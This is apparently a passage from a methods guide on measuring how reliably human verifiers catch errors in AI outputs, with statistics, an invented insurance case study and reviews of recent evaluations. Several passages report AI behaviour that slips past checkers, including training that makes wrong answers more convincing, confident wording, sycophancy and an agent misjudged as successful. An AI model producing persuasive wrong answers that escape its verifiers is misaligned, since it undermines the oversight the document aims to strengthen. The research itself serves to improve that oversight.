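| Beck and colleagues | Online workers with different attitudes and backgrounds | Accuracy, missed errors and false rejections | Not tested |

Experience seems to help verifiers most with catching errors that take knowledge to recognise, and much less with accepting correct outputs. To compare experience levels, researchers therefore need known-faulty items that include such errors.

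### Choosing the strata

A verifier's experience can mean years in a field, skill at the particular task or familiarity with AI systems. A doctor with 30 years of practice may be checking an AI-written report for the first time, while a junior colleague may have checked hundreds. Researchers should record the three separately so that they don't mistake an effect of one for an effect of another.

Years of experience are the easiest measure to record, but studies can define groups with the same name differently. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, divided readers into those with less than 5 years of experience, 5 to 9 years, and 10 years or more. Two of the three "very experienced" readers in the aneurysm study had 8 and 9 years in radiology, which would put them in the middle group. Their training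 in neuroradiology, which was more relevant to the task, distinguished them from the other readers.

Skill takes more work to measure because every verifier has to judge items with known answers, but it is closer to what researchers want to know. To measure familiarity with AI, they could record how many outputs from similar systems each verifier has checked. Yu and colleagues recorded only whether radiologists had any experience with AI tools, so someone who had tried one briefly could have been in the same group as a daily user.

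Researchers should decide on the strata before they see the results. Three measures of experience, each with four possible cut-offs, allow 12 comparisons. If experience had no effect and the comparisons were independent, 46% of studies would still find at least one difference significant at the 5% level. Real comparisons overlap, so the risk is lower, but still well above 5%. For example, in Yu and colleagues' study of 15 findings, familiarity with AI tools seemed to predict how much AI helped with detecting fluid in the lungs (p = 0.009), but the result was no longer significant once they corrected for the number of tests.

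The number of verifiers limits how finely researchers can divide them. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of cancer diagnosis with AI help and found between 2 and 18 readers in each, with a median of 5.5. Dividing the readers in a typical study into three groups would leave an average of fewer than two per group.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They recorded the qualified radiographers' experience in five bands, but two bands had only three and four people, so they merged all five to keep the group large enough. This put people in their first year of practice together with people who had more than 20 years. Another option is to include years of experience in the regression as a number, which avoids cut-offs. A simple version assumes that each extra year has the same effect,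 but the mammography results suggest that this may be wrong.

Splitting results by experience can't prove that experience causes a difference, even with well-chosen strata, because nobody assigns experience at random. Experienced verifiers may also have more time or better pay. In the translation study from Yandex, the professional linguists earned twice the hourly wage of the in-house annotators and spent more than twice as long on each segment. A comparison between systems can be fair without identifying the cause, as long as the verifiers in each stratum are similar for every system. But the cause matters to a company that plans to hire more experienced people and expects them to catch more errors.

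### Measuring skill on separate items

If researchers sort verifiers by skill, they need to measure the outcome on different items from those used for sorting. Otherwise the same luck affects both the sorting and the outcome. Suppose every verifier has a true detection rate, r, of 0.60 and judges 20 known-faulty items. Some will catch more than 12 by luck and others fewer. If researchers split them into a better and a worse half by these scores, the halves will have average detection rates of about 69% and 51% on the same items, although everyone is equally skilled. On new items, both halves would return to about 60%, an effect called regression to the mean.

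The same mistake can make AI help appear to benefit weak verifiers most. Suppose the verifiers judge 20 more items with AI help that makes no difference. Someone who caught 8 of the first 20 will typically catch about 12 the second time and appear to gain 4, while someone who caught 16 will appear to lose 4.

Yu and colleagues showed this with their radiologists. They first calculated each radiologist's unassisted error and benefit from AI using the same cases, and AI seemed to reduce error by an extra 0.36 points for every additional point of unassisted error (p < 0.001). The association was no longer significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements.

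Their equations show where the false association comes from. A radiologist's measured unassisted error is the true error u plus a chance component e. The benefit is the unassisted error minus the assisted error, so it contains e as well. If b is the true benefit, the slope of measured benefit against measured error is

**[Cov(b, u) + Var(e)] / [Var(u) + Var(e)]**

If the true benefit is unrelated to skill, Cov(b, u) is zero, but Var(e) in the numerator still makes the slope positive. Using separate cases removes that term, since luck on one set of cases is unrelated to luck on another.

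To avoid wasting data, Yu and colleagues left out each unassisted case in turn, estimated the radiologist's skill from the remaining unassisted cases, and used the omitted case to calculate the benefit. In a study of verifiers, researchers could randomly split the known-faulty items into two halves, use the first to sort verifiers into strata and the second to measure r, then swap the halves and average the results.

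Var(e) remains in the denominator, so a noisy measure of skill makes a real association look weaker than it is. Suppose verifiers' true detection rates average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and researchers measure each person's skill with 20 known-faulty items. Any association between skill and a separate outcome will then appear about two-thirds as strong as it really is. Yu and colleagues also corrected for this weakening. Using more items per person would reduce it, but adding verifiers would only make the estimate of the weakened association more precise.

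### Comparing the strata

Researchers should report a, r, Krippendorff's alpha and the number of verifiers for each stratum. In the opening example, novices and experts both accept 90% of correct outputs, but experts catch twice as many errors. If the system is right 80% of the time and verifiers make mistakes independently, alpha is 0.11 among novices, 0.43 among experts and 0.20 for a novice paired with an expert. A low alpha from a mixed group may therefore mean that one stratum is much less reliable than the other.

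Alpha can also make the less experienced stratum look more accurate than it is. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when several annotators have seen the same AI suggestion, and the mammography results suggest that inexperienced verifiers are the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

To find out whether experience matters more for one system than another, researchers need to test the interaction between experience and system, which is a difference between two differences. Experts catch 40 points more of system X's errors than novices do, but only 15 points more of system Z's, so the interaction is 25 points. Researchers can estimate it in a mixed-effects regression by adding a term for experience multiplied by system. Yu and colleagues used a similar term to compare how much AI helped different groups of radiologists, and accounted for repeated judgments by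 the same person and on the same case.

Finding a significant effect in only one stratum does not show that the strata differ. In the aneurysm study, the software's false alarms had a significant effect on the trainees' ratings (p = 0.002) but not on those of the qualified radiologists (p = 0.18) or the neuroradiologists (p = 0.59). The share of ratings that were certain of no aneurysm fell by 40 points among trainees and 13 points among radiologists, a difference of 27 points. A rough calculation that treats all the ratings as independent gives this difference a standard error of about 17 points, so it could be due to chance. The difference between trainees and neuroradiologists is larger, at 40 points with a similar standard error, but each group had only three people.

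Adding items can't make up for having too few verifiers, just as in comparisons between systems. In the mammography experiment, accuracy on wrong suggestions had a standard deviation of 9 to 14 points within each group. If verifiers' detection rates have a standard deviation of 12 points within each stratum, the difference between two strata of equal size has the following 95% margins of error.

| Verifiers in each stratum | Margin of error for the difference in r |
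|---|---|
| 3 | ±27 points |
| 5 | ±18 points |
| 11 | ±11 points |
| 20 | ±8 points |

With three verifiers per stratum, even a true gap of 20 points would usually not be statistically significant. A study that small may detect a gap as large as the one between the novices and experts in the opening example, but a null result from it is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter. Plotting each verifier's results next to the averages, as Dratsch and colleagues did, lets readers see whether one unusual person accounts for the difference.

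## Can the AI system change how well people check it?

The same verifier can catch most of one system's errors and miss many of another's. A system's confident wording, persuasive justifications or good reputation can lower the error-detection rate r even when the verifier's experience and effort stay the same.

Suppose systems X and Y are each right 80% of the time, and verifiers accept 95% of correct outputs from both (a = 0.95). The verifiers catch 80% of X's errors but only 60% of Y's.

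| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Errors that verifiers catch (r) | 80% | 60% |
| Outputs that verifiers accept | 80% | 84% |
| Corrected estimate, using r = 0.70 for both | 77% | 83% |
| Corrected estimate, using each system's own r | 80% | 80% |
| Accepted outputs that are wrong | 5% | 9.5% |

If researchers tested the verifiers on known-faulty items drawn equally from both systems, they would measure an r of 0.70. Using that figure in the Rogan–Gladen correction for both systems would increase Y's false lead from 4 points to about 6, because the correction divides the gap by a + r − 1, which is 0.65. Calibrating each system separately removes the false lead.

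A study of supervised use should still include the difference in r in its results, because nearly twice as many of Y's accepted outputs are wrong. Adjusting the difference away as verifier error would hide that.

Part of such a difference is shared by all verifiers and part is individual. If one verifier catches 80% of X's errors and 70% of Y's, and another catches 80% and 50%, the shared drop is the average, 20 points, and each verifier differs from it by 10. Adding verifiers averages out the individual part but not the shared part. The mixed-effects regression described earlier assumes that verifiers' reactions to a system average to zero, so it counts the shared part as higher quality for Y.

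### Wording and layout

*Critical or Compliant?* tested the effect of wording on its own. Each of 800 participants read one AI explanation of a moral judgement, written in a randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident tone, and decided whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These figures combine sound and flawed explanations, so some of the drop may come from participants reporting fewer errors in sound explanations. Confident wording may make people more reluctant to report any error, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

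The kinds of error a system makes also affect r. Participants caught 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions. Omissions were also the most common fault in unaltered explanations from six AI models.

The format of an AI system's reasoning can also affect how well people check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 participants GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, sometimes with a planted error. Participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time when the reasoning ran in plain steps, but 52.2% of the time when it started from a general template and then applied it to the problem. False alarms ranged from 7.7% for plain steps to 20.8% for reasoning split into subproblems, but each format received at most 50 judgements, so only a few people account for that gap.

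The most popular format was not the best one for checking. The largest group of participants, 26%, preferred reasoning that began with a plan, but with that format people found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct reasoning. Asking verifiers which outputs are easiest to check therefore cannot replace measuring a and r.

A better display can raise r too. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found the wrong step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph of the reasoning and 66.1% of the time with ordinary text. They took no longer with the graph. A comparison of two systems should use the same display for both, unless the display is part of the product under test.

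### Measuring error verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of what they call error verifiability, which is how well a system's justifications help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A rater judges an answer without its justification, then the same rater or a comparable one judges it with the justification. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was right. The measure, v_bal, is the accuracy of the second judgements, averaged across the four groups with equal weight.

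The table gives the results for AI judges checking the answers of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, to school maths problems.

| Accuracy with the justification | First judgement wrong | First judgement right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 56% | 78% |
| Right answers | 81% | 94% |

The average is 0.77. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, however accurate the system is. v_bal weights the groups equally whatever their size, so it is useful for comparing systems but can't replace a and r in the correction formula.

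To see how people use justifications, Zhu and colleagues had 19 university students judge answers to 40 competition maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight others with them. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each figure is based on about 150 judgements, so the difference could easily be chance. The justifications didn't appear to help these students, but the study doesn't show that they did harm.

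Zhu and colleagues then used AI judges to compare seven models on five sets of questions. The more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because the judges caught fewer of their wrong answers. Direct preference optimization, a training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, had a similar effect on one small model, Tulu 3.1-8B. After this training, judges who saw a justification caught 60.2% of the wrong maths answers that had fooled them without one, down from 71.7%. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding, described in the first section, that RLHF, a related method, made wrong answers more convincing to people.

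The comparison between models is weaker evidence about human verifiers because the AI judges agreed only moderately with the students (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5). An accurate model's remaining mistakes also tend to be on harder questions, so they could be harder to spot however the model presents them.

Rewriting the justifications while keeping the answers gives clearer evidence, because the error rate stays the same. Simplifying or restructuring the text had no consistent effect. On maths problems, v_bal rose by 0.02 to 0.08 when a model compared each justification with other attempts at the same question and pointed out where they disagreed. On factual questions, adding fact-checks from a stronger model raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09. A developer could therefore make a system's errors easier to catch without making the system more accurate.

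### When research increases confidence in a wrong answer

Extra time and outside sources may not protect verifiers who lack expertise. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always right. They estimated the probability of each option before seeing the answer, after seeing it, and after about 20 minutes of online research.

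The research made the verifiers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. Their final accuracy was 74%, about the same as if they had accepted every answer. Verifiers who accepted 90% of the right answers would need to reject only 26% of the wrong ones to reach 74%.

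Half of the participants also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. Their accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from that of the other half. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's answer before doing any research. The results therefore can't separate the effect of seeing a wrong answer from the difficulty of the questions, which these participants might have gotten wrong anyway.

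Showing people the case for both options may help. In the longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people discussed similar questions with an AI. Those who first read AI-written arguments for each option were more accurate on questions the AI got wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the AI alone.

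Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with an AI had outperformed both unaided people and the AI. On factual questions, accuracy was lower when conversations with the AI were longer. They suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the AI, although harder questions could also have led to longer conversations. A verifier who works this way catches only errors within their own knowledge. This would produce an individual verifier-by-system interaction, in which a nurse would catch more errors from a system that gives medical advice and a lawyer more from one that drafts contracts. For both, r would fall as the systems' errors moved outside the verifiers' knowledge.

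### Help from an AI assistant

Verifiers who use an AI assistant can adopt its mistakes. Google DeepMind researchers tested ways to limit this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. One group worked without help, and nine groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time.

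The most helpful assistance gave raters evidence without a verdict. When the fact-checker's own verdict was correct, raters who saw only search results and quotations from web pages were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When its verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time and unaided raters 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing sets of arguments and verdicts made no significant difference to their accuracy in either case.

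The benefit did not last as raters gained practice. In a later round, their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, search results and quotations no longer helped, and the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate than they were when working alone. Researchers therefore need to measure a and r again when verifiers gain practice or the assistant changes.

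An assistant that helps verifiers can also distort a comparison between two systems, X and Y. If the assistant judges X's outputs more accurately than Y's, verifiers who follow it will miss more of Y's errors, even if Y's outputs are no more persuasive.

### Reputation

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) examined how a model's reputation affects people's opinion of it. In the study, 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models to create an image, write an outreach message and invent humorous acronyms. Beforehand, a web page introduced the model either accurately or as a stronger or weaker one from the same family.

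Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The quality of the work depended on the model people actually used, and the model's description had no significant effect on it.

Morabito and colleagues also found that feeling the model had met expectations strongly predicted changes in people's ratings of usefulness and intelligence (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50). The quality of the finished work did not strongly predict these changes (−0.01 and 0.11).

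That contrast probably understates how much performance matters. Whether people think a model met their expectations is closely related to their general opinion of it. An AI judge scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.30, so a real link with performance could be hard to detect. The results from randomly assigning descriptions are better evidence that reputation affects ratings.

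The study shows why ratings of named systems are hard to compare. It doesn't show whether people miss more errors when a system has a good reputation, because it measured impressions rather than error detection. Unlike wording and layout, reputation comes from outside the outputs, so researchers who want to compare the outputs themselves should remove its influence.

### Does a baseline from one system apply to another?

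The difference between two acceptance rates is reliable only if verifiers' errors distort both rates equally. For one system, the distortion is the share of outputs that verifiers wrongly accept minus the share that they wrongly reject:

**p − θ = (1 − r)(1 − θ) − (1 − a)θ**

Verifiers wrongly accept 4% of X's outputs and wrongly reject another 4%, so the errors cancel out in X's score. They wrongly accept 8% of Y's outputs and wrongly reject 4%, which gives Y a false 4-point lead.

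In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (October 2026), Crayton studied the same problem in automatic scoring. Six AI models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that didn't exist. Follow-up prompts either asked the models to reconsider or pressured them, for example by expressing confidence that they knew the answer. An automatic scorer then labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. Crayton compared these labels with those of another AI model, so the study shows how scoring errors can vary between conditions but provides no direct evidence about human verifiers or differences between systems.

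The scorer did well overall on a balanced sample of 288 replies, with an F1 score of 0.916. F1 combines the share of the scorer's flags that were right with the share of unsupported claims it found. But its false-positive rate was 2.6% for one prompt and 33.3% for another. These rates come from small groups, and a test across all six prompts did not establish that the false-positive rate differed by prompt (p = 0.11).

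Stronger evidence comes from 300 combinations of model and question that both the scorer and the reference model labelled under the same prompts. The scorer's labels showed that telling a model it surely knew the answer raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with asking it to reconsider. The reference model's labels showed an increase of 2.3 points, which could have been chance. The scorer therefore overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), so a single good accuracy score had not been enough to validate the comparison.

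Correcting each condition separately did not solve the problem because there was too little calibration data. For another pair of prompts, the scorer measured a difference of 11.3 points and the reference model measured 7.0. A correction based on 48 labelled replies per prompt gave an estimate of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to draw known items from each system's own outputs, so that they have its wording, layout and typical errors. This takes many items. Detecting a difference in r between 80% and 60% takes about 80 known-faulty items per system, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. For a difference between 80% and 70%, Crayton's planning figure for error rates of 20% to 30% implies about 292. If a system is right 95% of the time, experts would have to review about 1,600 outputs to find 80 errors, even if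 they missed none.

Separate calibration also makes the corrected comparison less precise. With 300 outputs, 100 known-correct items and 100 known-faulty items per system, the corrected difference between X and Y has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. Pooling the known items reduces this to about 9.5 points but introduces the 6-point bias. Larger samples would shrink both margins but not the bias.

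Y's most persuasive errors may also fool the experts who label the known items, which would make Y's r look higher than it is. Labels that don't depend on reading the justification, such as those from running code or checking a calculation independently, avoid this problem.

Planting errors in each system's correct outputs takes less effort than collecting natural errors and preserves much of the system's style, but a planted error lacks the arguments the system would have made to defend its own mistake. In the study by Wen and colleagues, such arguments were part of the reason people accepted more wrong answers. A study that uses only planted errors could miss this effect, so researchers should compare them with at least a small sample of natural errors.

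Hiding each system's name takes little effort and reduces the influence of reputation, unless verifiers can recognise the system from its style. It does not remove the effects of wording and layout. Rewriting all outputs in one style would hide a system's identity better, but could also remove differences in r that users would experience. If users will know which system they are checking, researchers can show the names to a second group of verifiers and compare the two groups' a and r, though this roughly doubles the checking.

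Researchers should report the corrected error rate (1 − θ) and the detection rate r separately for each system, with their margins of error. If they can't calibrate r separately for each system, they can show how much the result depends on it. If r is between 0.60 and 0.80, the acceptance rates in the opening example imply that X is right 73% to 80% of the time and Y 80% to 85%. Both could be right 80% of the time, so these data alone can't show that Y is better.

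## How do the controls work together in one study?

The first study described here is invented, including its results. An insurance company wants to choose between two AI systems, X and Y, that answer customers' questions about their policies. Staff will check every answer before it goes out, so the company needs to know how often each system is wrong and how many of its errors the staff would miss. The verifiers are three novices with less than a year in the job and three experts with more than five years. The company expects each system to be right about 80% of the time.

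### Items, judgments and hours

Both systems answer the same 144 questions, which gives 288 real items. The same three verifiers judge both answers to a question. The six verifiers can form 18 trios that contain at least one novice and one expert, and each trio gets 8 questions. Each verifier therefore judges both answers to 72 questions, seeing X's answer first for half of them. The company hides the systems' names.

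To build the known items, two senior specialists check a random sample of 125 other answers from each system against the policy documents. For each system, the researchers keep 60 of the correct answers as known-correct items. They plant errors in another 20 correct answers, copying the kinds of mistake the specialists found, and add 20 answers with natural errors to make 40 known-faulty items. All six verifiers judge all 200 known items without knowing which items these are. In the last session, each verifier also rejudges 16 real items from earlier.

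| Items | Number | Verdicts on each | Total verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real items | 288 | 3 | 864 |
| Known-correct items | 120 | 6 | 720 |
| Known-faulty items | 80 | 6 | 480 |
| Repeats (16 per verifier) | 96 | 1 | 96 |
| **Total** | | | **2,160** |

At six minutes per verdict, the checking takes 216 hours, or 36 per verifier. Training adds 12 hours, and planting the errors adds 10. The specialists spend 20 minutes each per answer, or 167 hours in all, and about 20 more hours reviewing real items on which the verifiers disagree. The total is 425 hours, about half of which is ordinary checking.

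The design's one known weakness is that verifiers may be more alert than usual, because about 31% of what each one sees would be wrong, compared with an expected 20% in real use. Lowering that share to 20% would take 200 more known-correct items and 120 more hours of checking.

### What to fix before collecting data

The company should write down its main result first. Here it is the share of a system's answers that are wrong and that verifiers accept, (1 − r)(1 − θ). The plan should also state:

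- the smallest difference between systems that would affect the choice
- the definition of each experience stratum and its weight in the average
- the grounds for excluding a verifier or discarding a known item
- how to count ambiguous answers and missing verdicts
- whether each system gets its own a and r in the correction.

Any of these choices could change the winner if the company made it after seeing the results. In this study, the strata have equal weights and each system has its own r.

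He and Yu (2026), in *The Situated Identity Test*, plan a study of this kind but have not yet carried it out. It would check a program that scores whether AI characters stay true to an assigned life history. Three annotators who can't see the expected answers will first judge 500 responses, and the researchers may use the results to improve the program. The researchers will then freeze the program, and the annotators will judge 500 new responses solely to measure its errors. Both samples will contain extra rare and difficult cases, so the researchers will record how likely each case was to be chosen in order to reweight the averages. They will measure agreement between annotators using Krippendorff's alpha with bootstrap intervals, and settle disagreements by majority decision, with an adjudicator for three-way ties.

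### The order of analysis

Known items come first because the interpretation of every other result depends on them. In the invented results, novices and experts accept the same share of correct answers, but experts catch more errors, and both groups catch fewer of Y's errors.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Known-correct items accepted (a), either system | 90% | 90% |
| X's known-faulty items rejected (r) | 60% | 80% |
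| Y's known-faulty items rejected (r) | 40% | 70% |
| X's real answers accepted | 82% | 80% |
| Y's real answers accepted | 81% | 73% |
| X's corrected correctness rate | 84% | 86% |
| Y's corrected correctness rate | 70% | 72% |

**Agreement** on the real items, measured by alpha, is 0.29 for X and 0.36 for Y, far below Krippendorff's thresholds. It is more useful to compare these values with the alpha expected if verifiers made their mistakes independently, which, given the measured a and r, is about 0.30 for X and 0.22 for Y. X's alpha is close to the expected value, but Y's is higher, which suggests that verifiers are making the same mistakes on the same answers. The known-faulty items support this. Twelve of Y's 40 are omissions, and verifiers catch only 10% of those, compared with 74% of Y's other errors.

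When verifiers judge the same answer again, they reverse 9% of their verdicts, while two different verifiers disagree on about 22% of answers, so lasting differences between people account for much of the disagreement. The specialists review the 94 answers with split votes and decide that 9 could reasonably be judged either way, and the company reports those 9 separately.

The company compares the systems only after these steps. Averaged over both strata, verifiers accept 81% of X's answers and 77% of Y's, a gap of 4 points with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction widens the gap to 14 points and the margin to about 17. Even with 864 verdicts on real items, the company can't rule out a tie after the correction.

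The specialists' sample gives a second estimate of the gap. The specialists judged 105 of X's 125 answers correct (84%) and 90 of Y's 125 (72%), a gap of 12 points with a margin of error of 10. Combining the two estimates, weighted by their precision, gives a gap of about 13 points with a margin of 9. X is therefore probably more accurate than Y, provided that the specialists are right.

Given the specialists' error rates of 16% for X and 28% for Y, novices would let through wrong answers amounting to 6.4% of X's output and 16.8% of Y's, while experts would let through 3.2% and 8.4%. X is the better choice with either group. The 25-point gap in average r between novices and experts is less certain, because each stratum has only three people and the gap may not hold for other verifiers.

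### Reading the controls together

Each control can mislead when used alone, but some combinations narrow down the cause. In this table, "high" and "low" alpha mean higher or lower than expected from the measured a and r.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Rival explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High alpha, few known-correct items accepted | Verifiers share a standard that is too strict | The "correct" items contain real faults | Read the reasons for rejection and have a specialist recheck those items |
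| High alpha, few planted errors caught | Verifiers share a blind spot | The planted errors are harder than the system's own | Compare r by error type, and for planted and natural errors |
| Low alpha, good results on known items | The real items are ambiguous | The known items are too easy | Review the split votes and compare the difficulty of the two sets |
| Low alpha, poor results on known items | Verifiers lack skill | The instructions are unclear | Clarify the instructions and test the same people on new items |
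| System difference in only one stratum | The result applies only to verifiers like those | The other stratum misses the errors that separate the systems, or the difference is chance | Correct each stratum with its own a and r, then test the interaction |

The invented study shows the last pattern. Experts accept Y's answers 7 percentage points less often than X's, while novices accept them only 1 point less often. The company could use the raw verdicts to conclude only that experts prefer X. After correction, the gap is 14 points in both strata. The novices' raw gap was so small because they accepted many of the errors that made Y worse.

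A study can also show two patterns at once. If the verifiers all demanded perfect formatting and overlooked omissions, alpha would be high, but a and r would both be low. Retraining them to be more lenient would raise a, but they would still overlook omissions.

### How recent evaluations used the controls

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 often report how much their verifiers agreed, but fewer measure whether they were right. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the work of junior investment bankers, such as financial models and pitch presentations. Twenty-one bankers gave 172 ratings of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and never rated any of it ready to send as is. They did not rate human-made work on the same scale, although bankers had completed every task in the benchmark.

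A strict standard is unlikely to explain why the bankers accepted none of the models' work. If the ratings were independent, 172 rejections without an acceptance would make a true acceptance rate above about 1.7% unlikely. Even if the bankers would have accepted only 40% of their colleagues' work, the models' acceptance rate would be below about 5% of the rate for colleagues. The study therefore supports the conclusion that bankers seldom found these models' work ready to send. It doesn't show how far the models were from human quality, because bankers might also ask for small edits to most human work.

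In a separate check, two bankers marked 1,356 detailed criteria as met or not met. They agreed on 84.6%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Lau and colleagues report human kappas of 0.69 to 0.82, but the higher values compare each banker with a consensus that banker had helped form. Elsewhere in the study, bankers compared pairs of AI outputs without knowing which model had made them. Many later admitted that they had missed critical checks, such as whether a spreadsheet's key values were formulas or typed-in numbers. Including items with known faults could have measured how often bankers missed such checks.

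A possible blind spot also appears in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, CUAVerifierBench, includes 106 recordings of an AI agent carrying out tasks on websites. Two annotators judged each recording, after practising on 10 with known answers, and a third broke ties. The annotators first judged whether the agent had succeeded before seeing the verdict of an AI checking program. They then saw that verdict and could change their own.

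The annotators changed 34 verdicts, or 16.6%, and 31 of those went from success to failure. One annotator admitted giving too much credit to work that looked mostly correct. In one case, the agent found the requested list of maps but never gave it to the user. So the annotators seem to have overlooked some of the same kinds of failure. But they might also have deferred to the program, and the study can't separate the two explanations without failures that the researchers had established independently.

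The study also shows that kappa can fall even when people agree more. After the annotators saw the program's reasoning, they disagreed on 18 recordings instead of 21 or 22 (the paper gives both figures), yet kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53, probably because successes had become rarer. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their program agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The data support that, but such a program could still make the same mistakes as the annotators.

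In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, from PhD students to professors. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. They judged 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2 and somewhat less for two other models.

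A second scientist rated the criticisms of 27 papers. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which was 0.82, because most criticisms were correct. However, their figures imply that raters called about 89% of criticisms correct, and two people who did so at random would agree 80% of the time and have an AC1 of about 0.75. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the second agreed only about 36% of the time. The 6-point gap between GPT-5.2 and the best human reviewers depends on these unreliable ratings of "incorrect".

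The scientist who rated a paper's reviews also picked its best and worst human reviewers, so a reviewer could be called the best partly because the scientist happened to rate them generously. This probably makes GPT-5.2's shortfall in correctness look larger than it is. It also strengthens the study's main finding in the AI's favour, that 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer. But the AI criticisms followed a fixed format with quotations, so the scientists could probably recognise them, and their attitudes to AI could have affected either result.

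Kim, Yoon and colleagues applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to an AI judge that decided whether two criticisms made the same point. In a test on 164 hand-labelled pairs, the judge correctly classified 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching pairs. The correction matters here because two human reviewers rarely made the same point. If only about 3% of pairs match, roughly half of the pairs the judge labels as matches will be wrong.

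*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audits how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear. Its main weakness is its choice of verifiers. An AI judge scored 8,830 responses, and five people, including Keough and three family members, checked 73 of them. The five didn't know which model had written each response, but they were not blind to the study's hypotheses.

Keough discloses all this and withdraws an earlier Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 that could not be reproduced. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.58 on whether a response was sycophantic and 0.21 on how sycophantic it was. The 0.58 excludes one pair because one rater gave every shared item the same label. The AI judge agreed with the panel's yes-or-no verdicts at a kappa of 0.78, but the panel found only nine sycophantic responses and the judge missed three of them. Keough describes the panel as a consistency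 check. It can't establish that the AI judge's severity scores are right, and the study's comparisons between Gemini models depend on those scores.

**Comparing outputs directly** removes much of the effect of severity, because even a strict verifier has to choose one. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experts compared unlabelled work by people and AI models on 220 tasks from their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average. With the human work as a baseline, the study can measure how often experts prefer a model's work to a professional's. Both could be wrong, so these preferences don't measure how often either is acceptable.

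Experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If we ignore ties and assume the experts err independently, we would expect this rate if each picked the better work about 82% of the time. Such errors pull win rates towards 50%, so a model whose work was really better on 30% of tasks would appear to win about 37% of them.

| Evaluation | Verifiers | Agreement | Known items or human baseline | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
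| Lau and colleagues | 21 investment bankers; two for the detailed criteria | κ 0.69 on criteria | No human work among the 172 ratings | Model names hidden in paired comparisons |
| Rosset and colleagues | Two contract annotators per recording | κ 0.57 on success | 10 practice items | AI verdict hidden at first |
| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | 45 scientists, from PhD students to professors | κ 0.28, AC1 0.82 on correctness | Human reviews | AI reviews had a recognisable format |
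| Keough | Keough, three relatives and one other person | κ 0.58 on the verdict, 0.21 on severity | None | Model hidden, hypotheses not |
| *GDPval* | Experts in each occupation | 71% | Human work | Source hidden |

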